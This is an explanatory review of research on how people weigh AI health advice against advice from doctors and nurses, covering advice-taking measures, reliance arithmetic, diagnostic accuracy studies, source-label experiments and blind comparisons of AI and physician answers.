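# How people weigh AI advice against human experts on health decisions

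## What it means to give advice the right weight

Advice taking is the study of how people combine someone else's opinion with their own before they decide. Psychologists developed its methods with human advisers, and researchers in human-computer interaction now use them to study advice from artificial intelligence (AI). These methods suit health decisions well. Someone with a symptom may hear from a relative, a pharmacist, a nurse and a doctor, and many people now also ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT. When the advisers disagree, the person has to decide how much weight to give each one.

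Suppose a man of 50 gets a bad headache and thinks it's a migraine. He describes it to a chatbot, which replies that a tension headache is likely and that he can take aspirin and rest. His sister makes him call a nurse line anyway. The nurse asks how fast the pain came on and tells him to go to the emergency department now. He has his own guess and two conflicting recommendations.

The man is invented, but the advice he got from the chatbot closely resembles a real case. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, described it to the NPR reporter Katia Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Two people gave a chatbot the same medical scenario in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go straight to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin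 and staying at home. The condition in the scenario was life-threatening, so following the chatbot's advice was right for the first user but dangerous for the second, who had no way of knowing which detail was missing.

### How many people ask AI about health

Riddle reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. The most recent detailed US survey is *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, much as in the headache case. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

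Other polls give different totals, partly because they cover different periods. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults were using AI for health information at least monthly in June 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. West Health (2026), a research group that works with the pollster Gallup, found in late 2025 that one in four adults, or over 66 million people, had used AI for this in the previous 30 days. In a KFF poll from February and March 2026, 29% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health.

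Clinicians are still a much more common source of health information than chatbots. PBS cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which about 85% of adults got such information from providers at least sometimes, compared with roughly 2 in 10 from chatbots. People often use both. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults use a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and more than half of the recent users in the West Health survey had researched a question with AI before or after an appointment. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School who studies AI, told Riddle that those are good times to use AI, and that he discourages people from using it to judge emergencies.

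Many people have only the AI's advice to go on. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, drawing on the KFF poll from early 2026, reports that 58% of those who asked AI about physical health went on to see a doctor or other provider, while only 42% of those who asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. Uninsured people were more likely to ask AI (40%, against 31% of the insured). Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the advice is "substantially better than nothing", and for someone who can't afford an appointment, the realistic alternative may be no advice at all. The chatbot's answer should then be compared with having no advice rather than with seeing a doctor, but the person still needs to tell a good answer from a bad one.

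### The standard experiment

Researchers usually study this choice with the judge-advisor paradigm, in which the participant is the judge. In the full version, the judge reads a case, gives a first answer, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. The experimenter changes one thing between groups, such as whether the advice is attributed to a doctor or an AI, or whether the AI's advice includes a statement of doubt, and compares how the final answers change. A shorter version skips the first answer.

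*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a typical medical experiment. Its 192 participants each answered eight hard factual questions about medicine, and saw an AI's answer to each one. The researchers generated the AI's answers in advance, so everyone saw the same text, and picked them so that four were right and four were wrong. That balance is useful because it gives people as many chances to accept bad advice as good. It also means that the AI was wrong far more often than a usable medical adviser should be, and someone who always agreed with it would have scored four out of eight.

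Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say the man with the headache first puts the chance that something serious is wrong at 20%. An adviser tells him 60%, and he revises his estimate to 30%. He has moved 10 of the 40 points between his first estimate and the advice, so his weight on the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, 0.5 means he split the difference, and 1 means he adopted the adviser's figure. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. It falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Researchers often trim or drop such cases.

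Is 0.25 too little? The formula can't settle that, since it describes what the person did and contains nothing about who was right. There is a textbook answer for a simple case. If neither estimate leans systematically high or low, and the errors of the two are unrelated, the best weight on advice is

(person's error variance) / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared size of an estimate's miss. Two equally good judges should meet in the middle, at 0.5. If the man's guesses typically miss by 20 points and the adviser's by 10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. A weight of 0.25 would be right only if the adviser's typical miss were about 1.7 times as large as his own, which is hard to believe of a nurse and a layman.

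Health decisions also change less gradually than risk estimates, because a person either goes to an emergency department or doesn't. If the man would go at any risk above 25%, he goes if his estimate rises from 20% to 30% but stays home if it rises only to 24%. Depending on his starting estimate, a small weight on the advice can reverse his decision and a larger one can leave it unchanged.

For questions with fixed options, such as "go now" or "wait", researchers measure agreement or switching. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the adviser's. It is easy to collect but can mislead, because a participant who would have given the AI's answer 60% of the time anyway shows 60% agreement even if they ignore the advice. Switching is the share of cases in which the participant first disagreed with the adviser and then changed to the adviser's answer. It avoids this problem, but researchers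 must ask for an answer before giving the advice, which the short version of the experiment doesn't do.

Researchers also use questionnaires, in which participants rate how much they trust the adviser, how confident they feel in their own answer, or how likely they would be to follow the advice. These ratings are weaker evidence than a changed decision, because a person can give an adviser six points out of seven and still keep their first answer. Ratings also tend to cover the adviser as a whole, so researchers can't separate the occasions when the advice was right from those when it was wrong. Ratings and decisions can give different pictures of the same experiment. In two of the conditions that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, participants became less confident in their own answers without agreeing with the AI any more often. In a third, agreement rose. None of the conditions reliably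 improved accuracy.

Surveys of real users have the same weakness. Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed people who used chatbots for health information, and 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. The headache sufferer who got the aspirin advice might well have called it extremely or very helpful in the first hour or two.

A stated intention to follow advice is a bit better than a trust rating as a measure of the advice's weight, because it concerns a particular act. Whether participants change their answer after seeing the advice is a better measure still. But most participants are deciding for a patient described in writing, so they don't have to spend an afternoon in a waiting room if they switch to "go now", or face any harm if they wrongly switch to "wait".

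### Why following more often is the wrong target

Simple arithmetic shows that it is a mistake to look for a correct overall level of reliance, such as following the AI 70% of the time because it is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a person's first answer differs from the AI's on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 70 and the person is right on the other 30. If the person follows the AI on 70 questions picked at random, they will follow it on about 49 of the 70 where it is right (70% of 70) and keep their own answer on about 9 of the 30 where it is wrong (30% of 30), for a total of about 58 right answers. Someone who always follows the AI gets 70 right. Someone who follows it on 63 of the questions where it is right and only 7 where it is wrong also follows it 70 times, but gets 86 right: those 63, plus the 23 where the AI is wrong and they keep their own answer.

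| How the person treats the AI's answer | Right where the AI is right (of 70) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 30) | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never follows it | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows it 70 times at random | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Always follows it | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows it 70 times, mostly when it is right | 63 | 23 | 86 |

The random follower and the 86-point follower take the AI's advice equally often, but the random follower makes three times as many mistakes (42 against 14). An experimenter who reported only how often people took the advice could not tell the two apart.

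Researchers therefore count two kinds of error. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. The random follower makes 21 errors of each kind, and the selective follower makes 7 of each. Someone who always follows the advice never under-relies on it but accepts all 30 wrong answers. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, because that would require already knowing the answer.

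Being selective about AI advice helps only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Compared with always following the advice, they gain a point for each wrong answer they reject and lose one for each right answer they reject. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who rejects half of its errors and a quarter of its good advice gains 15 points but loses 17.5, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

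As the AI improves, people also need better judgement to benefit from being selective. If the selective person still accepts 90% of right answers and still rejects about 77% of wrong ones, but the AI is now right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, they score about 89. That is slightly worse than the 90 they would get by always following the AI. With the weaker adviser, the same judgement was worth 16 points.

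The count gives every error equal weight, but some medical errors are more harmful than others. Staying home with a brain bleed is much worse than spending an unnecessary evening in a waiting room. A sensible person will therefore need less evidence to follow advice to seek care immediately than advice to stay home, whether it comes from an AI or a human expert.

### How accurate each adviser is now

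The right weight depends on how often each adviser is right, and the accuracy of AI has changed quickly. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study that the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The study tested the company's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and generalist physicians on two sets of simulated cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical cases from emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

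Unlike a medical exam, this test reveals each case step by step. The solver starts with a few lines about the patient and has to ask for everything else. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes how this works. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases a finding only when the solver specifically asks for it. A second model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's care would be largely the same. MAI-DxO is one language model playing a panel of five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others' work. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose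 ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system revising its hypotheses and plans as each result comes in.

The physicians' score depends a good deal on their working conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they got 22% of the hard cases right without reference materials, so textbooks and online references raised their score by about 14 points. The physicians were also generalists, and the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty. In practice, a generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist, but the study included no specialist teams.

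Another study in *Science*, published on 30 April 2026, found a much smaller gap. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the cases came from real hospital records and that the model was a preview version of o1, which was already old by then. The model used only the written notes.

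We can use these percentages to approximate the 100 disagreements. If an AI is right in 83 cases out of 100 and a physician in 36 of the same 100, they must both be right in at least 19. That leaves at most 64 where only the AI is right and at most 17 where only the physician is. So when only one of them is right, it is the AI at least 79% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Microsoft's emergency cases and at least 58% for the April study. These figures are rough because they assume the averages would hold on a shared set of cases. Still, a person who knew only these scores and had to side with one adviser on every case of this kind should pick the AI.

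The man with the headache knows less than that, and his case is different. The hard cases in the Microsoft test included no patients who were healthy or had something harmless, as Nori and colleagues pointed out about their earlier version, so the test could not measure how often the system would find disease in someone who had none. Most headaches are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters a great deal for him. Neither the test on hard cases nor the one on emergency cases measured whether patients ended up better off. He is also presumably using an ordinary chatbot rather than MAI-DxO, and ICT&health cites earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots diagnosed poorly.

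The largest omission for his purposes is probably a real patient. In the set-up that Nori and colleagues describe, the Gatekeeper answers questions about the patient's history in clinical language from a complete file, so it never leaves out a detail such as the headache being the worst of the patient's life. A real user has to volunteer that detail or the chatbot has to ask for it, so the same system could be an excellent adviser to one person and a poor one to the next. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The company has given no start date.

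## Identical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

Accuracy scores help show how much weight AI advice deserves. To measure how much weight it loses because people think it comes from an AI, researchers give all participants the same advice and change only the source label, which tells them who gave it. If one group rates the advice lower, the wording can't be the reason.

Most of these experiments used only sound advice, so they can detect under-reliance but can't show whether an AI label makes people usefully wary of bad advice.

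### A doctor, a chatbot, or both

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,280 people in all. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform. In each one, a layperson asked a question (about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux) and received one reply. The researchers told a third of the participants that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had written them together. The joint description was true of every reply, because the researchers had drafted them all with ChatGPT 3.5 and a doctor had then edited them and checked their accuracy.

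In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. Those told that the replies came from a doctor rated them as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those told that they came from an AI. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group, and 0.28 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one in the doctor group would give the higher reliability rating roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

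Replies credited to a doctor and an AI together were rated almost the same as replies credited to an AI alone. They scored below replies credited to a doctor alone by d = 0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy.

The second experiment used 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. It found the same pattern and also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. They were less willing when it was labelled as coming from an AI, with or without a doctor's supervision (d of at least 0.31). Since the advice was sound, this is under-reliance, though the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

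The AI label didn't lower every rating. Participants found the replies equally easy to understand whoever they thought had written them. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. Of those told the replies came from a doctor, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the AI with a doctor. These differences are small enough to be chance. Saving a link probably reflects curiosity more than trust, but it was the only measure of what participants did rather than how they rated the replies.

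Reis and colleagues also excluded the 137 people in the second experiment who couldn't say afterwards who the advice had come from. Their results therefore apply to people who noticed the label, and the average effect on everyone shown a label is probably smaller.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, varied the content of the advice as well as its source. In July 2025 they asked 1,502 US adults to read conversations between a fictional patient and one of three advisers: a registered nurse answering through an online portal, an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, and another, who had chest discomfort, asked whether to go to the emergency room.

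Half the participants saw advice that fitted common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat or seeking emergency care immediately. The other half saw advice that the researchers considered accurate but most people wouldn't expect. In this version, full-fat dairy was acceptable as long as the patient ate fewer carbohydrates, and the chest discomfort was to be managed as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

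| What participants saw | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The human nurse scored highest on both questions. The two AI advisers' scores didn't differ reliably, so the AI nurse's supposed medical training made no clear difference. All three advisers scored well above the middle of the four-point scale, so participants on average thought the patient should take the AI's advice too.

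Whether the advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as its source did (a gap of 0.34 points, against 0.40 between the human nurse and the AI nurse). Intuitiveness had a larger effect than the source on ratings of whether the patient should take the advice (0.28 against 0.16). Participants marked counterintuitive advice down by similar amounts whichever adviser gave it.

But the chest-pain case probably exaggerates the importance of intuition. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice on the "should take it" question was 0.41 there and only 0.16 in the cholesterol case. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. But the intuitive advice about chest pain was also the cautious advice, and people who can't check either version have good reason to need more convincing that someone with chest discomfort can stay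 at home. The cholesterol case is a cleaner test, and its gap of 0.16 is the same as the average gap between the human nurse and the AI nurse, so I think intuition mattered about as much as the source.

Both gaps show under-reliance, since all the advice was accurate. If people judge advice by whether it sounds right, they would probably accept wrong advice just as readily when it sounds right, whether it comes from a nurse or an AI, but the researchers didn't test this.

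A third conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, tested whether people think an AI is more neutral on a morally sensitive subject. Participants saw no difference in political bias between the AI advisers and the nurse, and again found the nurse's advice more credible.

On average, the study's participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7, the AI nurse's at 4.8 and ChatGPT's at 4.9. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, as measured by their agreement with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor", tended to rate the AI nurse higher (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse lower (−0.08), although the correlation for the human nurse is weak enough to be chance. They did not tend to rate ChatGPT higher. Landrum and colleagues suggest that sceptics like an adviser that has medical expertise but is outside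 the medical establishment, and that ChatGPT lacks the expertise.

Most sceptics probably still thought the human nurse more competent than the AI nurse, but by a smaller margin than other people did. Going by the published averages and spreads, each standard deviation of extra scepticism goes with a rating about 0.25 points higher for the AI nurse and 0.10 points lower for the human nurse. At that rate, the two ratings would be equal at about 2.2 standard deviations above average scepticism, a level that only one or two people in a hundred reach. This part of the analysis was also exploratory, so it needs repeating before health services rely on it.

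### Fracture advice from radiologists or an AI

In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) measured decisions rather than ratings. They ran two experiments, each with 46 people recruited online, who looked at 196 X-rays of limbs, half of them with a fracture. Each image appeared below a verdict and its supposed source, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. They saw all the images twice, once with advice labelled as coming from an AI and once with advice labelled as coming from humans. The humans were supposedly other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. Between 33% and 40% of the advice was wrong, so the experiments could detect over-reliance as well as under-reliance.

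The AI label slowed people down slightly but hardly changed their answers. In the radiologist experiment, participants took 47 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. When there was no fracture and the advice was correct, they agreed with 92% of the radiologists' verdicts and 88% of the AI's. When there was a fracture, the label did not reliably affect agreement. In the experiment where the human advisers were other participants, the delay was 90 milliseconds and the label had no reliable effect on agreement.

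Whether the advice was right mattered far more than its labelled source. In the radiologist experiment, when the images showed a fracture, participants agreed with 84% of correct verdicts and only 22% of wrong ones. That is fairly close to appropriate reliance, but participants could see the X-ray themselves, and the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to spot. Patients rarely get such help. The man with the headache in the earlier example has nothing comparable to look at, so the source of the advice may influence him more.

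To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and evidence for "disagree" build up over time until one reaches a threshold and the person responds. People might respond slowly to an AI because they find its advice less informative, which would make the evidence build up more slowly. Or they might want more evidence before responding, which would raise the threshold.

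In the first experiment, the threshold appeared to be higher for the AI, which suggests people were more careful with it. The evidence from the radiologist experiment was less clear. The model's estimated probability that the threshold was higher for the AI was 82% for agreeing with correct advice, but only 31% for disagreeing with it.

In the same model, participants were inclined to agree with advice from any source, and this inclination was between 5 and 30 times as strong as the effect of the AI label. Some of the agreement was reasonable, because most of the advice was correct. But the result suggests that a general readiness to accept advice could affect how people use an AI more than any dislike of machines does. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the advice, so the results show that they agreed with it but not whether it changed their minds.

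### When the doctor uses AI

AI advice may also reach patients through their doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The participants, 489 in the first experiment and 570 in the second, were mostly employees studying part-time, with an average age of about 25. In one version, the doctor used no AI. In another, an AI highlighted features in images of the patient's retina. In a third, it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

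In the first experiment, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor studied the images before looking at the AI's output or looked at both together.

| How the doctor used AI (second experiment) | Trust in the decision | Belief that the provider overlooks what is unique about the patient | Willingness to follow the advice |
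| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, viewed together with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, viewed after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, viewed together with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, viewed after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor only when the doctor saw it before forming an opinion. Participants' comments suggest this was because many worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. Some wanted the doctor to commit to a diagnosis first and then use the AI as a second opinion. Highlighting raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI, though it hadn't done so reliably in the first experiment.

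The order in which the AI and the doctor contributed may help to explain why supervision didn't help in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. In the second experiment, they described the mixed replies as a chatbot's answers that a doctor had revised and supplemented, the same AI-first order that made Schaffernak and colleagues' participants uneasy. Reis and colleagues didn't vary the order, so this is only a plausible explanation.

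Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did. The first experiment found no reliable differences in willingness. In the second, people were less willing to follow a doctor who had seen the suggested diagnosis alongside the images than one who had used highlighting, but not reliably less willing than to follow a doctor who used no AI. All four visits ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, so participants may have wanted to be safe regardless of what they thought of the method. They might have been more hesitant to accept an AI-assisted result that said nothing was wrong.

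Another experiment found a penalty for any use of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points with no mention of AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.16 for diagnosis. Software for paperwork is unlikely to make a doctor's medical judgement worse, so some of the penalty seems to come from the mere mention of AI. Schaffernak and colleagues' results suggest that explaining more fully what the doctor does with AI can remove that penalty.

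### Why people mark AI advice down

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean a preference for human advice over comparable advice from a machine, and "algorithm appreciation" to mean the opposite. Three explanations for aversion come up repeatedly in the medical research.

The best-known explanation comes from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019). In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, they propose that people expect an AI to treat them as an average case and miss what is different about them, a belief they call uniqueness neglect. Participants who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use medical AI. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

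The result about care for somebody else is hard to reconcile with later data. If people worry only about their own uniqueness, they shouldn't object to an AI advising a stranger. But Landrum and colleagues' participants judged advice to a fictional patient and still preferred the nurse's, so uniqueness neglect can't be the only reason for their preference.

Schaffernak and colleagues measured the belief directly and found it was strongest in the condition where trust was lowest. That fits the theory, but participants gave both ratings at the same time, so anyone who disliked the doctor's use of AI for another reason could have given bad marks for both. In the first experiment, the effect on this belief was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded for misremembering how the doctor used AI.

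A simpler explanation is that people think the AI is less competent. Researchers can test this by telling people how accurate each provider is, as Longoni and colleagues did in three experiments on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed the published averages and found that people preferred the AI whenever it was more accurate than the human. For skin cancer screening, the average was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

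Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that being an AI counts against a provider, but that better accuracy or a lower price can make up for it. They also pointed out that better accuracy won people over less when the more accurate provider was an AI than when it was another human. Both sides can be right about this. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) answered in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* that readers had already overlooked how other advantages can outweigh resistance to AI. They named two articles that cited the 2019 experiments as proof that people resist AI even when it is more accurate.

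Neither Reis and colleagues nor Landrum and colleagues gave participants any accuracy figures. Pezzo and Beckstead suggest that people without such figures probably assume the computer is worse. Patients who knew how MAI-DxO performed against physicians, and believed the results, might well prefer it. Judging by the AI nurse's scores, calling an AI a specialist doesn't seem to be enough to make people prefer it.

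Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues pooled 163 earlier studies in a meta-analysis covering 93 kinds of decision, medical and otherwise, and over 82,000 reactions from participants, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable AI seems at each kind of decision and how much the decision calls for personal treatment. The supplement to the paper, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, gives the average preference (d) for the groups formed by splitting both ratings at the median. Positive values of d mean that people preferred the AI.

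| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher perceived AI capability | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower perceived AI capability | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred the AI only when it seemed capable and the decision was impersonal. They avoided it when it seemed less capable, even for impersonal decisions. MIT lists medical diagnosis and therapy among the decisions for which people want a human who can recognise their circumstances. If that is right, evidence of accuracy may reduce aversion to medical AI without ending it, though Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis gives more reason for optimism.

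These averages may also be out of date. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to current chatbots. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They describe consumers' resistance to AI as changing rapidly and often resulting from how researchers study it. Landrum and colleagues still found a penalty for AI advice in mid-2025, and experience with AI didn't remove it. Participants who had used AI more rated all three advisers higher, including the human nurse.

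The remaining explanation is that people distrust AI advice because they find it less empathetic. In survey comments from *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people said they trusted AI less because it lacked empathy and accountability. Reis and colleagues' participants rated the same advice as less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it. But they also rated it as less reliable, by almost exactly the same amount, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a lack of empathy caused the distrust.

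Two other results suggest that empathy explains less of the difference. In the meta-analysis, the emotional content of a decision made little difference once the researchers took capability into account. For decisions at which AI seemed more capable, the average preference was 0.07 when the decision was less emotional and 0.18 when it was more emotional. For the other decisions, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50 respectively. In the X-ray experiments, the advice was a verdict of one or two words, too short to convey warmth, yet people still took longer to respond when it came from an AI.

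## Doctors' and AI's answers compared without labels

Doctors and AIs write differently, which matters in ordinary use, but experiments that change only the source label leave this out. To find out how people react to the writing itself, researchers collect answers from both, remove the names and ask people to rate them. The AI's answers often get higher ratings, even though people give lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from an AI.

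For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online platform where registered doctors answer patients. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions.

Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1). Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy (56% of answers), and the rest counted as low accuracy (44%). One "yes" and three "maybes" add up to 9, so the low-accuracy group could include answers that no physician had called inaccurate.

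The researchers drew 30 answers from each group, added 30 of the doctors' replies, and ran three online experiments with 100 people each. Every participant read ten question-and-answer pairs picked at random.

One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the tube that doctors use to drain the air. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The answer is smooth and sounds careful, and a layperson couldn't tell from it that a doctor would disagree.

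### Whether people can tell who wrote an answer

In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly for 50% of the doctors' replies, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, about the rate expected by chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) also found little evidence that people can identify AI-written advice. Participants read advice about diabetes or back pain. Neither training in recognising AI text nor living with the condition helped them. The paper cites an earlier study in which people did better, correctly identifying about 65% of both chatbot and human answers.

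Some AI text is much easier to recognise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience each spotted at least 69 of ChatGPT's 70 replies. Those replies had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians'. In the HealthTap experiments, by contrast, the doctors' and GPT-3's answers both averaged between 40 and 47 words. Removing the label therefore doesn't always hide the source, and readers who recognise a chatbot's style may mark its answer down as if they had seen an AI label. The physicians did do better in the 2025 comparison.

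### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated everything else from 1 to 5, imagining that they were the patient.

| | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
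| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. Inaccurate AI answers also scored slightly higher on all three, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Average scores for following the advice and seeking medical attention didn't differ reliably between the three kinds of answer.

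Appropriate reliance depends on whether people can tell the AI's accurate answers from its inaccurate ones. Participants called accurate answers valid only slightly more often than inaccurate ones. If people followed every answer they called valid and rejected the rest, then out of 100 AI answers in the study's proportions, they would reject about 6 of the 44 inaccurate ones and 3 of the 56 accurate ones. This would leave them about three answers better off than accepting everything. With an AI that was right 90 times in 100, the same judgement would leave them about three answers worse off.

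### Whether this is overtrust in AI

Shekar and colleagues call the result overtrust, and participants did trust the inaccurate answers too much. They judged 87% of those answers valid and rated their willingness to follow them at 3.85 out of 5 on average. This is over-reliance, at least in what people said they would do.

The result of the second experiment is harder to call overtrust in AI. Participants didn't know that an AI had written any of the answers, so they can't have given AI too much weight as an adviser. They failed to spot doubtful medical text, and might have done just as badly with doubtful text from doctors. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had sorted only the AI's answers by accuracy.

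Rating the AI's answers and the doctors' replies equally would be a mistake only if the doctors' replies were clearly better. Shekar and colleagues asked six more physicians to judge both without knowing which was which, and the physicians' ratings showed no reliable difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower on all three measures.

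Different people did the two sets of ratings, so the gap may not be entirely due to the label. But if physicians do rate AI answers lower when they know the source, the original accuracy grades are also in some doubt, because the three physicians who knew the source had helped produce them. A few AI answers may have been put in the low-accuracy group partly because an AI wrote them.

The doctors' replies were also a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors usually post on such forums voluntarily, and probably try to be useful rather than thorough. Someone who prefers GPT-3's answer to a doctor's quick post may still prefer what that doctor would say in an appointment.

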